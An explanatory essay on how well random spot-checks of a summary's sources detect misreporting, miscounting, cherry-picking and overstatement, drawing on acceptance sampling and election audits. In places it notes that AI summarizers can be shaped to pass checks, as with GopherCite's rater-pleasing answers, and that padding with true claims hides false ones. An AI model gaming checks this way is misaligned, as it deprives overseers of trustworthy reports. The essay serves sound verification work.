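# Spot-checking summaries of many sources, and how well it detects distortion

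## What it means to spot-check a claim about many sources

Most people learn what research has found from summaries. Doctors read reviews of drug trials, officials read briefings, and a growing number of people ask an AI system to search the literature and write a report. They often come away with a sentence like "most studies find X". This is an *aggregate claim*, a statement about a body of sources as a whole, and it can depend on dozens of papers the reader will never read.

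A *spot check* is a way to test such a claim that takes little effort. The reader opens a few of the sources and compares them with what the summarizer wrote about them. Tax authorities similarly audit a few returns and hope to learn something about the rest. How much a reader learns depends on the kind of error and on whether the summarizer wrote the summary with the check in mind.

People can rarely check everything. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured the material behind reports that seven AI research tools wrote in answer to open-ended questions. Depending on the tool and the set of questions, the average report drew on 9 to 49 documents, and the documents behind a typical report totaled 35,000 to 255,000 words. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem in digital libraries, where software can generate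 many more claims than the staff can inspect.

Even specialists can misjudge many claims in their own fields. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a single claim can take hours to verify and that one AI report may contain hundreds. They asked PhD-level specialists to judge claims from AI reports in the specialists' own fields, including hidden test claims whose answers the researchers already knew. Working unaided, the specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right, even though they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

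### Why one good quotation is not enough

The people who rate AI answers during training face the same problem, with less time per answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tried to make this job manageable with GopherCite, a language model that answered a question and attached a word-for-word quotation from a web page (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). Raters could decide whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it without reading the page. On a set of short factual questions, they judged 80% of the best version's answers both plausible and supported.

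Spot-checking works well when a single sentence in a source answers the question. For example, one reliable page containing the words "western Asia" can settle where the ancestors of the domestic goat came from.

"Most studies find X" is a different sort of claim, because no sentence in any one study can establish it. A writer could accurately quote a study that found X whether nearly all studies found it or only three did. Quoting an earlier review doesn't help much either, since the reader then has to ask whether the reviewer counted correctly.

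Menick and colleagues noted that citing a study can look convincing to someone who does not know that several other studies failed to replicate it. They suggested that a second AI system that looks for evidence against the answer might expose such cases. They also noted that some claims cannot be supported by any short quotation. For example, to show that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", somebody has to go through the articles and count. They wrote that "statistical claims require stronger protocols" but left those protocols to others. Checking a random sample of the sources is about the simplest option.

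### Four distortions

A reader can check a claim about many sources only if the summarizer discloses what it rests on. The *source list* is the set of sources that the summarizer names as the basis for the claim. In a *source table*, the summarizer also states what each source found. If the claim is about "most" studies and the reader has only a list, they cannot tell which studies are supposed to make up the majority, so they have nothing definite to compare a study with.

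The most obvious error is a *misreported source*, meaning a listed source whose contents do not match what the summarizer attributes to it. A notorious case began with a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980, which reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had received narcotics. In a 2017 editorial in the *BMJ*, the physician William Becker writes that later authors had cited the letter 608 times, mostly as evidence that addiction is rare in patients on prescription opioids. According to CBS News, most of them did not mention that the letter concerned only people in hospital, and one wrote that a group of pain patients was "literally at no risk for addiction". Anyone who opened the letter could have quickly seen that it covered only hospital patients.

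*Miscounting* means getting the total wrong while describing each source correctly. The cause may be bad arithmetic, which a reader can catch by adding up the source table without opening any papers. Double counting is harder to spot. In *Overstating the evidence* (2009), the statistician Stephen Senn collected examples from leading medical journals. One was a *JAMA* analysis of a class of drugs for chronic lung disease. It counted one trial twice, once on its own and once in a publication that pooled it with another trial.

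*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could judge each item in a long text and then add up the results. The leading models of the time struggled even at moderate lengths. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models count distinct items less reliably as the text grows, and addresses this by giving the model a small separate counter.

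*Cherry-picking* is listing sources that favour a conclusion and leaving out comparable ones that do not. If four of a drug's ten trials were favourable, a reviewer who lists only those four can describe each one accurately and still mislead readers. Cherry-picking can also be unintentional. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) explains that an AI research tool can do it because what it finds early affects its next query, which documents it chooses and when it stops looking. The citations in the resulting report may all be correct. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish between support from a text and support from the scientific consensus.

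*Overstatement* is a conclusion stronger or broader than the sources together warrant, even if the summarizer reports each one correctly. Singha Roy and colleagues, who call their version of this "smoothing", found it in every tool they tested. In one of their examples, an AI report concluded that three techniques for saving computation would together keep a very large model fast. Each technique had saved computation in some settings, but none of the evidence came from a test of all three at once, and each can add overhead of its own. In other cases the tool stated a result from one experimental setup as a general rule.

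Dropping a condition can count as misreporting or as overstatement, depending on where it happens. If the summarizer's entry for a study leaves out that all the patients were in hospital, and so presents the finding as one about patients in general, it misreports the study, and a reader can discover this by opening the source. If the entries are all fair and only the headline conclusion omits the condition, the conclusion is overstated, but a reader who compares every entry with its study will find nothing wrong.

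### What a correct count is worth

Even if the summarizer avoids all of this and the count is right, counting is a crude way to read evidence. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call it vote counting in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the handbook that the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane publishes for its reviewers. They remark that review authors often do it without realising, through phrases such as "most studies found", and then fail to disclose the rule they used to classify each study.

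The rule for counting a study as favourable matters a good deal. Some authors count a study only if its result reached statistical significance, a method that McKenzie and Brennan label "unacceptable". A small study can find exactly the same effect as a large one, miss the threshold because it had too few patients, and be counted as finding no benefit. McKenzie and Brennan accept counting by the direction of the effect when the data allow nothing better, though that method also ignores the size of the effects and of the studies. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a section of Daniel Nettle's online statistics textbook, gives an example in which two small studies with 50 participants between them find an effect and one study of 550 people finds almost none, so the vote is two to one in favour. A plain count also gives a careless study the same weight as a careful one.

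Several papers may also share one dataset. In *Collecting data*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, Li, Higgins and Deeks tell reviewers to treat the study as the unit and link all its reports. In *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) looked for antidepressant trials that had no article of their own, and found 23 of them in 107 publications that pooled data from several trials. One trial of duloxetine appeared in 44 publications and another in 36. Of the 107 publications, 88 had a positive slant. Someone counting these papers could find a large majority that doesn't represent many patients.

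AI systems can treat two papers on the same trial as independent evidence even when they can identify that the papers share a trial. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave the model GPT-5.5 the first report of a migraine-drug trial called STRIVE. When they asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial, the model answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they asked it to weigh the evidence in separate runs, it treated a later analysis of STRIVE as independent confirmation five times out of five. Two other groups of trials, on asthma and kidney disease, gave the same result. In two later test cases, an instruction to group the papers by trial removed the error.

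Checking a count is still worthwhile, because people do write "most studies find X", readers act on it, and whether that majority exists has a definite answer. But confirming the count establishes only how many studies found X.

### The example: 60 studies

One made-up case makes the distortions easier to compare. A summarizer reports that most studies support a certain treatment. The source list has 60 studies, and according to the source table, 42 support the treatment and 18 do not. In this example, the 60 studies are separate and everyone agrees on what counts as support. The summary is consistent with three quite different situations.

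- **Version A.** The summarizer has misreported at least 12 of the 42 studies, which do not in fact support the treatment. That leaves at most 30 supporters out of 60, so the majority is false.
- **Version B.** Every entry in the table is accurate. The full literature, however, has 150 studies, and only 60 of those support the treatment. The summarizer has listed 42 of the 60 supporting studies and just 18 of the other 90.
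- **Version C.** Every entry is accurate and the summarizer has left nothing out, but the wording of the conclusion drops conditions that the studies' authors state. Perhaps the treatment helped only patients with severe disease, and the summary recommends it for everyone.

The reader sees the same table in each version. In version A, the reader can find the error by opening the right study. In version B, the problem is that 90 studies are missing from the list. The *sampling frame* is the list from which the checker draws the sample. If the checker uses the summarizer's own source list as the frame, the sample can never include a study that the summarizer omitted. In version C, the reader has to compare the wording of the conclusion with the studies, which is a different task from confirming that the entries are correct.

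### What a check can get right and wrong

The *detection probability* is the chance that a check of a given size finds at least one sign of an existing distortion. It rises with the number of studies the reader opens and the number of bad entries. It also depends on whether readers recognise a bad entry on sight, and the specialists' 60.8% is a reason not to assume that they will.

A check can also produce a *false alarm*, in which the checker objects to a sound summary. The checker may have misread the study, or the study may be ambiguous. Overstatement is especially open to dispute because it is a matter of degree. When two people scored the same 73 AI-written claims for Singha Roy and colleagues, using the same instructions and a five-point scale, their scores were identical for 58% of the claims and within one point of each other for 96%. A real mistake can cause a false alarm too, if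 the checker takes it as proof that the whole summary is wrong. Senn, for example, reports a coding mistake of his own that moved an estimate from 0.42 to 0.39.

The direction of the errors often separates a slip from a distortion. *Skew* means errors that run mostly one way. If a summarizer wrongly moves six studies into the supporting column and six others out of it, the total is still right despite twelve errors. Twelve errors that all favour the treatment produce version A. An archived edition of Cochrane's handbook makes the same distinction between bias, which is systematic error, and imprecision, which is random error. How much skew a conclusion can withstand depends on the *margin*, which is the share of sources the summarizer counts as supporting the claim minus the share it counts as not supporting it. If it counts 42 studies as supporting the claim and 18 as not supporting it,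 the margin is 40 percentage points.

So far we have assumed that the check does not influence the summaries. An *optimizing summarizer* is a person or AI system whose summaries are shaped by what passes the check, whether or not it intends to deceive. GopherCite was a mild early case. In one test it produced 16 candidate answers to each question and presented the one that a model of the raters' preferences scored highest. On a set of questions designed to invite false answers, raters judged 59% of the results plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and cited the company's slogan as evidence.

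The last distinction is whether a checker can draw the same study twice. This can happen when sampling *with replacement*, where each study goes back on the list before the next draw, but not when sampling *without replacement*, where each study is removed once drawn. Real checkers sample without replacement to avoid rereading the same study. The formulas are simpler with replacement, and the two methods give nearly the same answer for a handful of draws from a long list. With a list of 60 studies, the gap between them widens as the sample grows.

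## How many checks it takes to find a misreported source

In version A of the example, at least 12 of the 60 entries in the source table are wrong. The calculation here assumes exactly 12. A reader draws a few of the 60 studies at random and compares each one with its entry. We assume for now that the reader recognises every wrong entry in the sample and that a single one is enough to flag the summary. The distortion then goes undetected only if every study in the sample is one of the 48 with correct entries.

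### The chance of drawing only sound entries

The first study checked has a 48/60 chance of being reported accurately. If it is, 47 of the remaining 59 are also reported accurately, so the chance for the second is 47/59. If the second is accurate too, the chance for the third is 46/58. Multiplying the three gives 0.51, so a reader who stops after three studies has about an even chance of finding no misreporting.

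The same reasoning works for any list. With N sources, of which d are misreported, and n checks without replacement, the chance of missing all the misreported ones is

(N−d)/N × (N−d−1)/(N−1) × … × (N−d−n+1)/(N−n+1) = C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The ratio is the fraction of possible samples that contain no bad entry. One minus this ratio is the detection probability.

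In version A, the chance of missing the distortion is 31% after five checks, 9% after ten and just under 5% after twelve. If the reader drew only from the 42 favourable entries, where all the errors are, eight checks would give a 95% chance of catching it. A single misreported source is much harder to find. The chance of missing it after checking n of N sources is 1 − n/N, so the reader would have to open 57 of the 60 studies to have a 95% chance of finding it.

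A shortcut avoids the factorials. If entries were drawn with replacement, every factor in the product would be 1 − d/N, and the product of n such factors is close to exp(−nd/N) when the share of errors is small. Both approximations slightly overstate the chance of a miss, so the shortcut tends to give too many checks, such as 15 instead of 12 for version A. It is also easy to remember, because nd/N is the average number of bad entries in a sample of n. When that average is three, the chance of finding none is about 5%.

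This arithmetic comes from factory inspection. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) used probability theory to decide how many pieces from a batch, or "lot", an inspector had to examine before accepting it. Statisticians now call this acceptance sampling. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) published ready-made plans that the Bell telephone system had been using. They set the "Consumer's Risk", the chance of accepting a lot at the worst quality the buyer will tolerate, at 10%. The "Producer's Risk" is the chance that a lot of ordinary quality fails the sample.

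If the inspector rejects a lot over a single defect, lowering one of the two risks raises the other. For lots of 1,000 pieces with a tolerance of 3% defective, an inspector could examine 75 pieces and allow no defects, or examine 170 and allow two. Both plans hold the Consumer's Risk at 10%. But if the factory normally turned out 0.45% defective pieces, 29% of lots would fail under the first plan and only 4% under the second. Failed lots had to be inspected in full, so the second plan required less inspection overall, an average of 205 pieces per lot compared with 340.

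Dodge and Romig treated a failed sample as a reason to examine the rest of the lot, not as an estimate of how bad the lot was. That seems sensible for summaries too. Finding one wrong entry among six is a good reason to keep checking, even though it is weak evidence about how many of the other 54 are wrong.

### What a clean result rules out

Often the reader has no particular number of errors in mind and wants to know what a clean result means. Suppose n checks find no errors. If a share p of the sources were misreported, the chance of this would be about (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. If the share of misreported sources were higher than this, n checks would find no errors less than 5% of the time.

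This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of operations. The paper calls it Hanley's formula and gives it for samples of more than 30. Its origin is unknown, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

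If a reader checks some of the sources and finds none misreported, dividing three by the number of checks gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence. Thirty clean checks put the rate below about 10%. The rule somewhat overestimates the limit in smaller samples. After ten clean checks it gives 30%, when the exact figure is 26%. The limit is slightly lower still when the list of sources is short, because the reader has already found some of them to be accurately reported.

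By the exact formula, as many as 22 of the 60 sources could be misreported and six checks would still have more than a one-in-twenty chance of all coming back clean. That limit falls to 15 for nine clean checks and 11 for twelve. A reader who checks six studies and finds no misreporting is therefore still far from ruling out version A.

The "95%" means that a summary above the limit would rarely pass, not that this particular summary has a 95% chance of being below the limit. To estimate that chance, the reader also needs to know roughly how common bad summaries are.

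### How much a pass is worth

Feliks Bańka and Jarosław Chudziak of the Warsaw University of Technology work this out in *More Claims, Less Evidence*. They define the *predictive value of pass*, or PVP, as the probability that a document is reliable given that it passed a partial check. Their model has only two kinds of document. A reliable one contains no false or unsupported claims and always passes. An unreliable one contains d of them among its N claims, and passes with the miss probability derived above, which they call q. If a share p of all documents are reliable, then reliable documents that pass make up p of the total, and unreliable documents that pass make up (1−p)q. Hence

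PVP = p / (p + (1−p)q)

Suppose half of all summaries are flawless and the other half are like version A. After six clean checks, q is 0.245, so the probability that the summary is flawless rises from 50% to 80%. After twelve clean checks, it is 95%.

The main result is that a pass is weaker evidence when a document is longer, if the number of checks and the number of false claims stay the same. Each factor in the miss probability q has the form 1 − d/(N−j), where d is the number of false claims, N is the total number of claims, and j is the number already drawn. Adding true claims increases N, which makes d/(N−j) smaller, so every factor grows and q grows with them. In very short documents the sample may be bound to include a false claim, in which case q is zero and cannot fall. Since q is in the denominator of the PVP, adding true claims can only lower the PVP or leave it level. A writer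 could therefore make two false claims less likely to be caught by adding true ones.

Bańka and Chudziak tested this on documents assembled from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims already labelled as supported or unsupported by text and tables. For each setting they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable documents and simulated 20 random spot-checks of each, with p set at 0.5. When each spot-check covered five claims and each unreliable document contained two false ones, increasing document length from 10 to 80 claims raised the share of unreliable documents that passed from 0.220 to 0.880. The pass rate for all documents rose from 61% to 94%. The PVP fell from 0.820 to 0.532, so an 80-claim document that passed was only slightly more likely to be reliable than the 50% assumed before checking. FEVER, a similar collection based on text alone, gave nearly the same figures.

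More checks helped, but not dramatically. When bad documents had five false claims out of 80, going from three checks to ten cut the share of them that passed from 81.9% to 50.0%, and raised the share of passing documents that were good from 55.0% to 66.7%.

The setup all but guaranteed these results. The formula gives 0.222 and 0.878 for the two bad-pass rates in the main test, and the simulated checker read the label of each claim it drew, so the content of the claims made no difference. The experiments confirm the arithmetic, but they don't measure how many false claims real AI reports contain or how well people spot them. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they assumed a perfect checker and uniform random sampling, and that in real documents some claims matter more than others and errors may be correlated.

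The starting share of reliable documents, p, also matters. If p is 90%, passing five checks out of 80 raises the probability that a document is reliable only to 91%. The model's standard is also strict, since one false claim makes a document unreliable. A claim about "most" studies usually still holds when one entry in 60 is wrong, because it only requires that a majority of the studies support it.

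The model also gives the number of checks a reader needs. With p at 0.5 and two false claims, reaching a PVP of 0.8 takes 5 checks on a 10-claim document and 40 on an 80-claim one. Reaching 0.9 takes 7 and 53. The right target depends on the stakes. If accepting a bad document does four times as much harm as accepting a good one does good, the reader should accept only at a PVP of 0.8 or more. Five checks that find no errors are then enough for a 10-claim document, where they give a PVP of 0.82, but not for a 20-claim one, where they give 0.64.

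### Do longer lists need more checks?

Forty checks out of 80 is discouraging, and it seems to contradict the factory tables. For a tolerance of 10% defective and a factory that rarely made a bad piece, Dodge and Romig's plans set the sample at 17 pieces for lots of 21 to 50, and only 23 for lots of 601 to 800.

Recent work in computing agrees with the tables. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) applies the same formula to damaged files in online storage, and notes that for a fixed fraction of damaged files, the total number of files hardly matters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), on auditing AI models that a company trains and runs for its clients, gives an example in which 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation are corrupted. Checking ten blocks catches the tampering about 65% of the time. Ten checks on a much shorter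 list, 60 sources with six misreported, find at least one misreported source 68% of the time.

Both results are correct, because one fixes the share of bad entries and the other fixes their number. The length of the list affects exp(−nd/N) only through d/N, the share of bad entries. The number of checks needed therefore doesn't depend on the length if the share stays at 10%, but grows in proportion to the length if the number of bad entries stays at six. This table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one bad entry, calculated with the exact formula.

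| Sources on the list | 20% misreported | 10% misreported | Exactly 6 misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 16 | 7 |
| 60 | 12 | 23 | 23 |
| 600 | 14 | 28 | 235 |

Bańka and Chudziak found the same contrast. When a fifth of the claims in every document were false, increasing the number of claims per document from 10 to 80 lowered the PVP only from 0.819 to 0.761. When every document had two false claims regardless of its length, the same increase lowered the PVP from 0.817 to 0.531.

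Which column applies depends on how the errors arise. If a summarizer misreads one study in ten, the share of errors stays roughly constant however long the list is, and a couple of dozen random checks will probably find one. If someone slips two invented findings into a long and otherwise careful report, the last column applies, and a random spot-check will probably miss them. This matters less for aggregate claims, since a few wrong entries can rarely overturn a comfortable majority.

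This assumes that the sources on a list form a single batch. Dodge and Romig warned against lumping together pieces made under different conditions. If an AI tool read 40 of the papers in full and only the abstracts of the other 20, it would be better to sample the two groups separately.

### Testing a published rule of thumb

Advice on how many citations to check is usually a percentage. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a chapter of an online guide to using AI in research, suggests verifying the 20 to 30 percent of citations that the main argument depends on and spot-checking the rest. Because readers choose that 20 to 30 percent for importance rather than at random, finding them all correct reveals little about the others.

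*Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) contains a more specific rule. The study compared six versions of a review about food systems, written with varying amounts of help from the AI model Claude. In a conversation reproduced in an appendix, one of the researchers asked Claude for practical advice. Claude recommended checking the source of every major empirical claim, as well as a random 10–15% of citations. If fewer than 90% of the sampled citations are accurate, it said, the synthesis shouldn't be trusted without a thorough review. Lahlou and colleagues don't repeat this rule in their own conclusions, but it is the sort of advice people follow, and it is precise enough to test.

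Checking 10–15% of a list of 60 sources means six to nine checks. A single error among them fails the summary, because one error in six is 83% accuracy and one in nine is 89%, both below the 90% line. If six of the 60 sources are misreported, the summary's overall accuracy is exactly 90%, and it passes 52% of the time with six checks and 36% of the time with nine. With the 12 misreported sources of version A, it still passes 25% of the time with six checks and 11% with nine.

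The rule also fails some good summaries. A summary with only three misreported sources is 95% accurate, but it fails 28% of the time with six checks and 39% with nine. The next table shows a summary's chance of passing when the list is shorter or longer.

| Sources | Checks | 5% misreported | 10% misreported | 20% misreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 90% | 81% | 63% |
| 20 | 3 | 85% | 72% | 49% |
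| 60 | 6 | 72% | 52% | 25% |
| 60 | 9 | 61% | 36% | 11% |
| 600 | 60 | 98% | 61% | 2% |
| 600 | 90 | 99% | 59% | 0.5% |

With 20 sources the rule is close to useless. A summary that gets a fifth of its sources wrong passes about half the time or more. With 600 sources it separates good summaries from bad ones very well, but the reader has to open 60 to 90 papers. (The 10% column stays near 60% on the long list because that summary is right on the line, and a sample with exactly 90% accuracy passes.)

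Checking a fixed percentage of entries can easily miss errors in a short list, because the chance of catching any depends on how many there are, and a short list cannot contain many. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a way to audit records that their owner keeps private. When each item has a 10% chance of selection, the audit selects at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but a lone bad item only 10% of the time. The reviews that Lahlou and colleagues compared drew on sets of 31 papers, for which the percentage rule means about four checks. If four of the 31 papers were misreported, a reader making four checks would find none of them 56% of the time.

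With the 90% line, an extra check can make a summary with errors more likely to pass. One error in nine checks is 89% accuracy, which fails, but one error in ten is exactly 90%, which passes. On the list of 60 sources with 12 misreported, the chance of passing therefore rises from 11% at nine checks to 35% at ten.

Acceptance sampling avoids this by setting the allowed number of errors together with the sample size. Suppose the reader wants version A to have at most a 10% chance of passing. They can make ten checks and allow no errors, or make 17 and allow one. A good summary, with two misreported sources out of 60, fails the first plan 31% of the time but the second only 8%. Dodge and Romig also offered plans in which an inconclusive first sample leads to a second one. These usually reduced the total inspection by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as half. This may be the most useful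 version for someone reading papers in an evening, who could open ten and, if exactly one is wrong, open some more before deciding.

### Checkers who overlook errors

The calculations so far hold only if the reader recognises every misreported source they open. Dodge and Romig likewise assumed that inspection "never overlooks a defect", which is more plausible for an inspector measuring the brightness of lamps than for someone skimming a clinical trial. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* notes that its probabilities are for selecting a bad item, and that they become detection probabilities only if the reviewer then identifies the defect. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harmful events in a trial that recorded none.

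Let s be the chance that the reader notices the error when opening a misreported source. Each check then finds an error with probability s × d/N instead of d/N, and the chance of missing everything becomes roughly exp(−snd/N). The reader needs about 1/s times as many checks to reach the same detection probability. The bound from the rule of three rises from 3/n to 3/(sn), which is 5/n for a reader who notices 60% of errors.

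The exact calculation gives slightly fewer checks when the list is short. If the sample contains k bad entries and the reader spots each with probability s, the reader overlooks all of them with probability (1−s)ᵏ, and averaging over the possible values of k gives the chance of a miss. For version A, a 95% chance of detection takes 12 checks with a perfect reader, 16 with s at 0.8 and 22 with s at 0.6. If only six sources are misreported, it takes 23 checks with a perfect reader and 39 with s at 0.6. The rule of thumb is also less reliable with an imperfect reader. With s at 0.6, the reader finds no error in the summary with six misreported sources 68% of the time after six checks and 56% of the time after nine.

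Nobody has a general figure for s. The specialists' 60.8% is only a rough guide, because it combines false claims they accepted with true claims they rejected, and judging a claim against a whole field is probably harder than comparing one entry with one paper. Lahlou and colleagues found that the errors in AI summaries of single papers were minor, sometimes subtle, and visible only to someone who had read the paper. Comparing concrete details, such as sample sizes or the number of interviews, worked best. This suggests that s depends partly on how specific the entries in the source table are. An entry that gives the number of patients, the outcome and the size of the effect is quick to confirm or refute, whereas "broadly supportive" is open to interpretation.

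Extra checks cannot always make up for a low s. A reader with an s of 0.6 who opens all 60 studies still has only a 60% chance of noticing a single misreported one. A second reader would raise that to 84% if the two overlooked errors independently, which is optimistic when the study itself is confusing. When errors are widespread, though, a second reader catches more by opening new studies than by rereading the first reader's. If two studies are both misreported, reading each once catches 1.2 errors on average, while reading one of them twice catches 0.84 at best.

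False alarms also add up. A reader who wrongly rejects 5% of accurate entries will object to at least one entry in a flawless summary 26% of the time in six checks and 46% of the time in twelve. False alarms take less work to correct than missed errors, because the reader only has to recheck the few entries they objected to, rather than every entry they passed.

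## How many checks it takes to test the word "most"

"Most" can still be true when some entries in the source table are wrong. In the example, it stays true with up to 11 wrong entries among the 42 supporting ones and becomes false with the twelfth. A reader testing the word therefore has to consider the size of the claimed majority as well as the number of errors.

Election officials have much the same problem. They want good evidence that the reported winner won, without recounting every ballot. *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits* (Stark, 2008) proposed counting a random sample of precincts by hand, and counting more if the sample left too much doubt. This idea became the *risk-limiting audit*, in which officials examine randomly chosen ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted them all. Texas began its first one in November 2026,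 after a US Senate race with a reported lead of 12 percentage points. According to *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026), officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to make the selection random.

The *risk limit* is the largest chance that a wrong result will survive the audit. With a 10% limit, the audit corrects a wrong result at least 90% of the time. It never overturns a right one, because only a full hand count can change the result. Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017), in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, point out that officials could meet this standard by ordering a full recount 90% of the time and doing nothing otherwise. The hard part is meeting it with much less work when the result is right.

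### Polling: reading the ballots afresh

In a *ballot-polling* audit, officials draw ballots at random, read them by eye, and check whether the reported winner is far enough ahead in the sample. They don't use the machines' readings of individual ballots.

Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, describe a version that needs only pencil and paper. Suppose the reported winner got 60% of the valid votes. The auditors subtract a small allowance, say one percentage point, and start with a score of 1. They then draw ballots one at a time, putting each back before the next draw. They multiply the score by 1.18 (twice 59%) for each vote for the winner and by 0.82 (twice 41%) for each vote for anyone else. If the score rises above 9.9, they confirm the result and stop. If it falls below 0.011, they count everything by hand. An audit can end after as few as 14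 ballots, because 14 votes in a row for the winner bring the score to 10.15.

The score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the vote was a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.18 or by 0.82, which average to 1, so on average the score doesn't grow. Someone who starts a fair game with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching $10. The auditors can therefore look at the score after every ballot without exceeding the risk limit.

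The number of ballots to check increases quickly as the race gets closer. Lindeman and Stark expect the audit to take 120 ballots on average if the winner's true share is 60%, 480 if it is 55%, and 3,860 if it is 52%. Going from 60% to 55% halves the margin, from 20 points to 10, and quadruples the sample.

*DiffSum* (Rivest, 2018) gives a simpler rule. The auditors stop when the square of the winner's lead in the sample exceeds a constant c times the number of ballots sampled. If the true margin is m, the expected lead in n ballots is nm. Its square exceeds cn once n exceeds c/m², so the required sample grows as 1/m².

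Rivest also quotes an approximation for the average sample size in BRAVO, a widely used polling audit with a running score like the one above. It is about 2 ln(1/α)/m², where α is the risk limit and m is the lead as a fraction of the vote. For a 12-point lead, as in Texas, and a 10% risk limit, this is about 320 ballots. Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, looked at 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008 and found a median expected sample of 307 ballots.

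When an election result is right, the number of ballots needed to confirm it depends very little on how many people voted. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 of California's 13.7 million ballots would have been enough to confirm Barack Obama's 61.1% in 2008. Several hundred ballots can therefore be enough for a whole state. Radcliffe quotes one critic of the Texas audit who complained that it "only looks at a fraction of the votes" and who also wanted officials to investigate whether everyone who voted was eligible. The second objection is better, because reading more ballots cannot answer it. A poll of the 60 listed studies likewise tests a claim only about those 60.

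### Comparison: checking ballots against a record

A *comparison* audit requires a record of how the voting system read each ballot. The auditors first add up the recorded readings to check that they match the announced totals. They then draw ballots at random and compare each one with its recorded reading.

This takes fewer ballots because the auditors are looking for errors and don't have to estimate anyone's share of the vote. A misread ballot can change the winner's lead by at most two votes, when the machine gives the winner a vote that belonged to the runner-up. If the reported lead is a fraction m of all ballots and the winner actually lost, the machines must have misread at least m/2 of the ballots. Ruling out an error rate of m/2 with 95% confidence takes about 6/m clean checks, by the rule of three. For a 10% risk limit, 2.3 replaces the three, giving 4.6/m. Lindeman and Stark use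 4.8/m, slightly more because their formula allows for a few errors.

The sample size therefore grows as 1/m. In a two-candidate race with a five-point margin and a 10% risk limit, a comparison audit needs 96 ballots if it finds no errors. A polling audit of the same race needs about 1,840 ballots by Rivest's approximation.

The saving depends on having a separate record for each ballot. If the machines report only a subtotal for each batch, auditors must count a whole batch to check one number. In Connecticut, with a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, auditors would examine around 1,200 ballots if they compared single ballots and more than 500,000 if they compared batches (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026, *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*). Georgia's 2022 audit examined over 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculates that a newer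 method called ONEAudit would have needed about 1,300.

It also depends on fixing the record before anyone knows which ballots the auditors will draw. Lindeman and Stark describe how Merced, California, did this in 2011. The voting machines could not report their reading of each ballot, so the county made digital images of all 7,120 ballots and a graduate student read them with software he had written. The organisers posted his readings online before the audit so anyone could confirm they didn't change. Four people then supplied two digits each to start the random selection. The auditors compared 198 ballots with the posted readings, found no differences and stopped. If the student had been able to edit his readings after the draw, he could have passed the audit by getting only those 198 right.

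### What a source table saves

In a summary, the studies take the place of the ballots, and the source table takes the place of the machine's readings. The reader can use the comparison design if the table has an entry for every study and the summarizer cannot change it after the draw. Saving a dated copy before the draw is enough to meet the second condition. A table with only subtotals, such as "14 of the 20 studies in children support the treatment", is much less useful, because the reader would have to open all 20 studies to check that subtotal.

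In the example, the reader first adds up the table to confirm that it gives 42 and 18. If the claimed majority is false, at least 12 of the table's 60 entries are wrong, as in version A, and checking 12 entries at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

Eight checks are enough if the reader checks only studies in the supporting column. Errors in the other column would mean that more studies support the treatment, which could only strengthen the claim.

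Gouleakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2017), in *Certified Computation from Unreliable Datasets*, reach the same strategy from a more general problem. They ask how many records someone must verify to be confident that invalid records haven't inflated a total. Their method draws each record with a probability proportional to its contribution to the total. In a count of supporting studies, each supporting entry contributes one and the others contribute zero, so the method checks only the supporting column. If invalid records make up more than a fraction ε of the total, each check has at least an ε chance of finding one. The number of checks needed is therefore about 1/ε, multiplied by a constant that depends on the confidence required. They show that estimating the total of the valid records can take about 1/ε² checks, the same gap as between comparison and polling.

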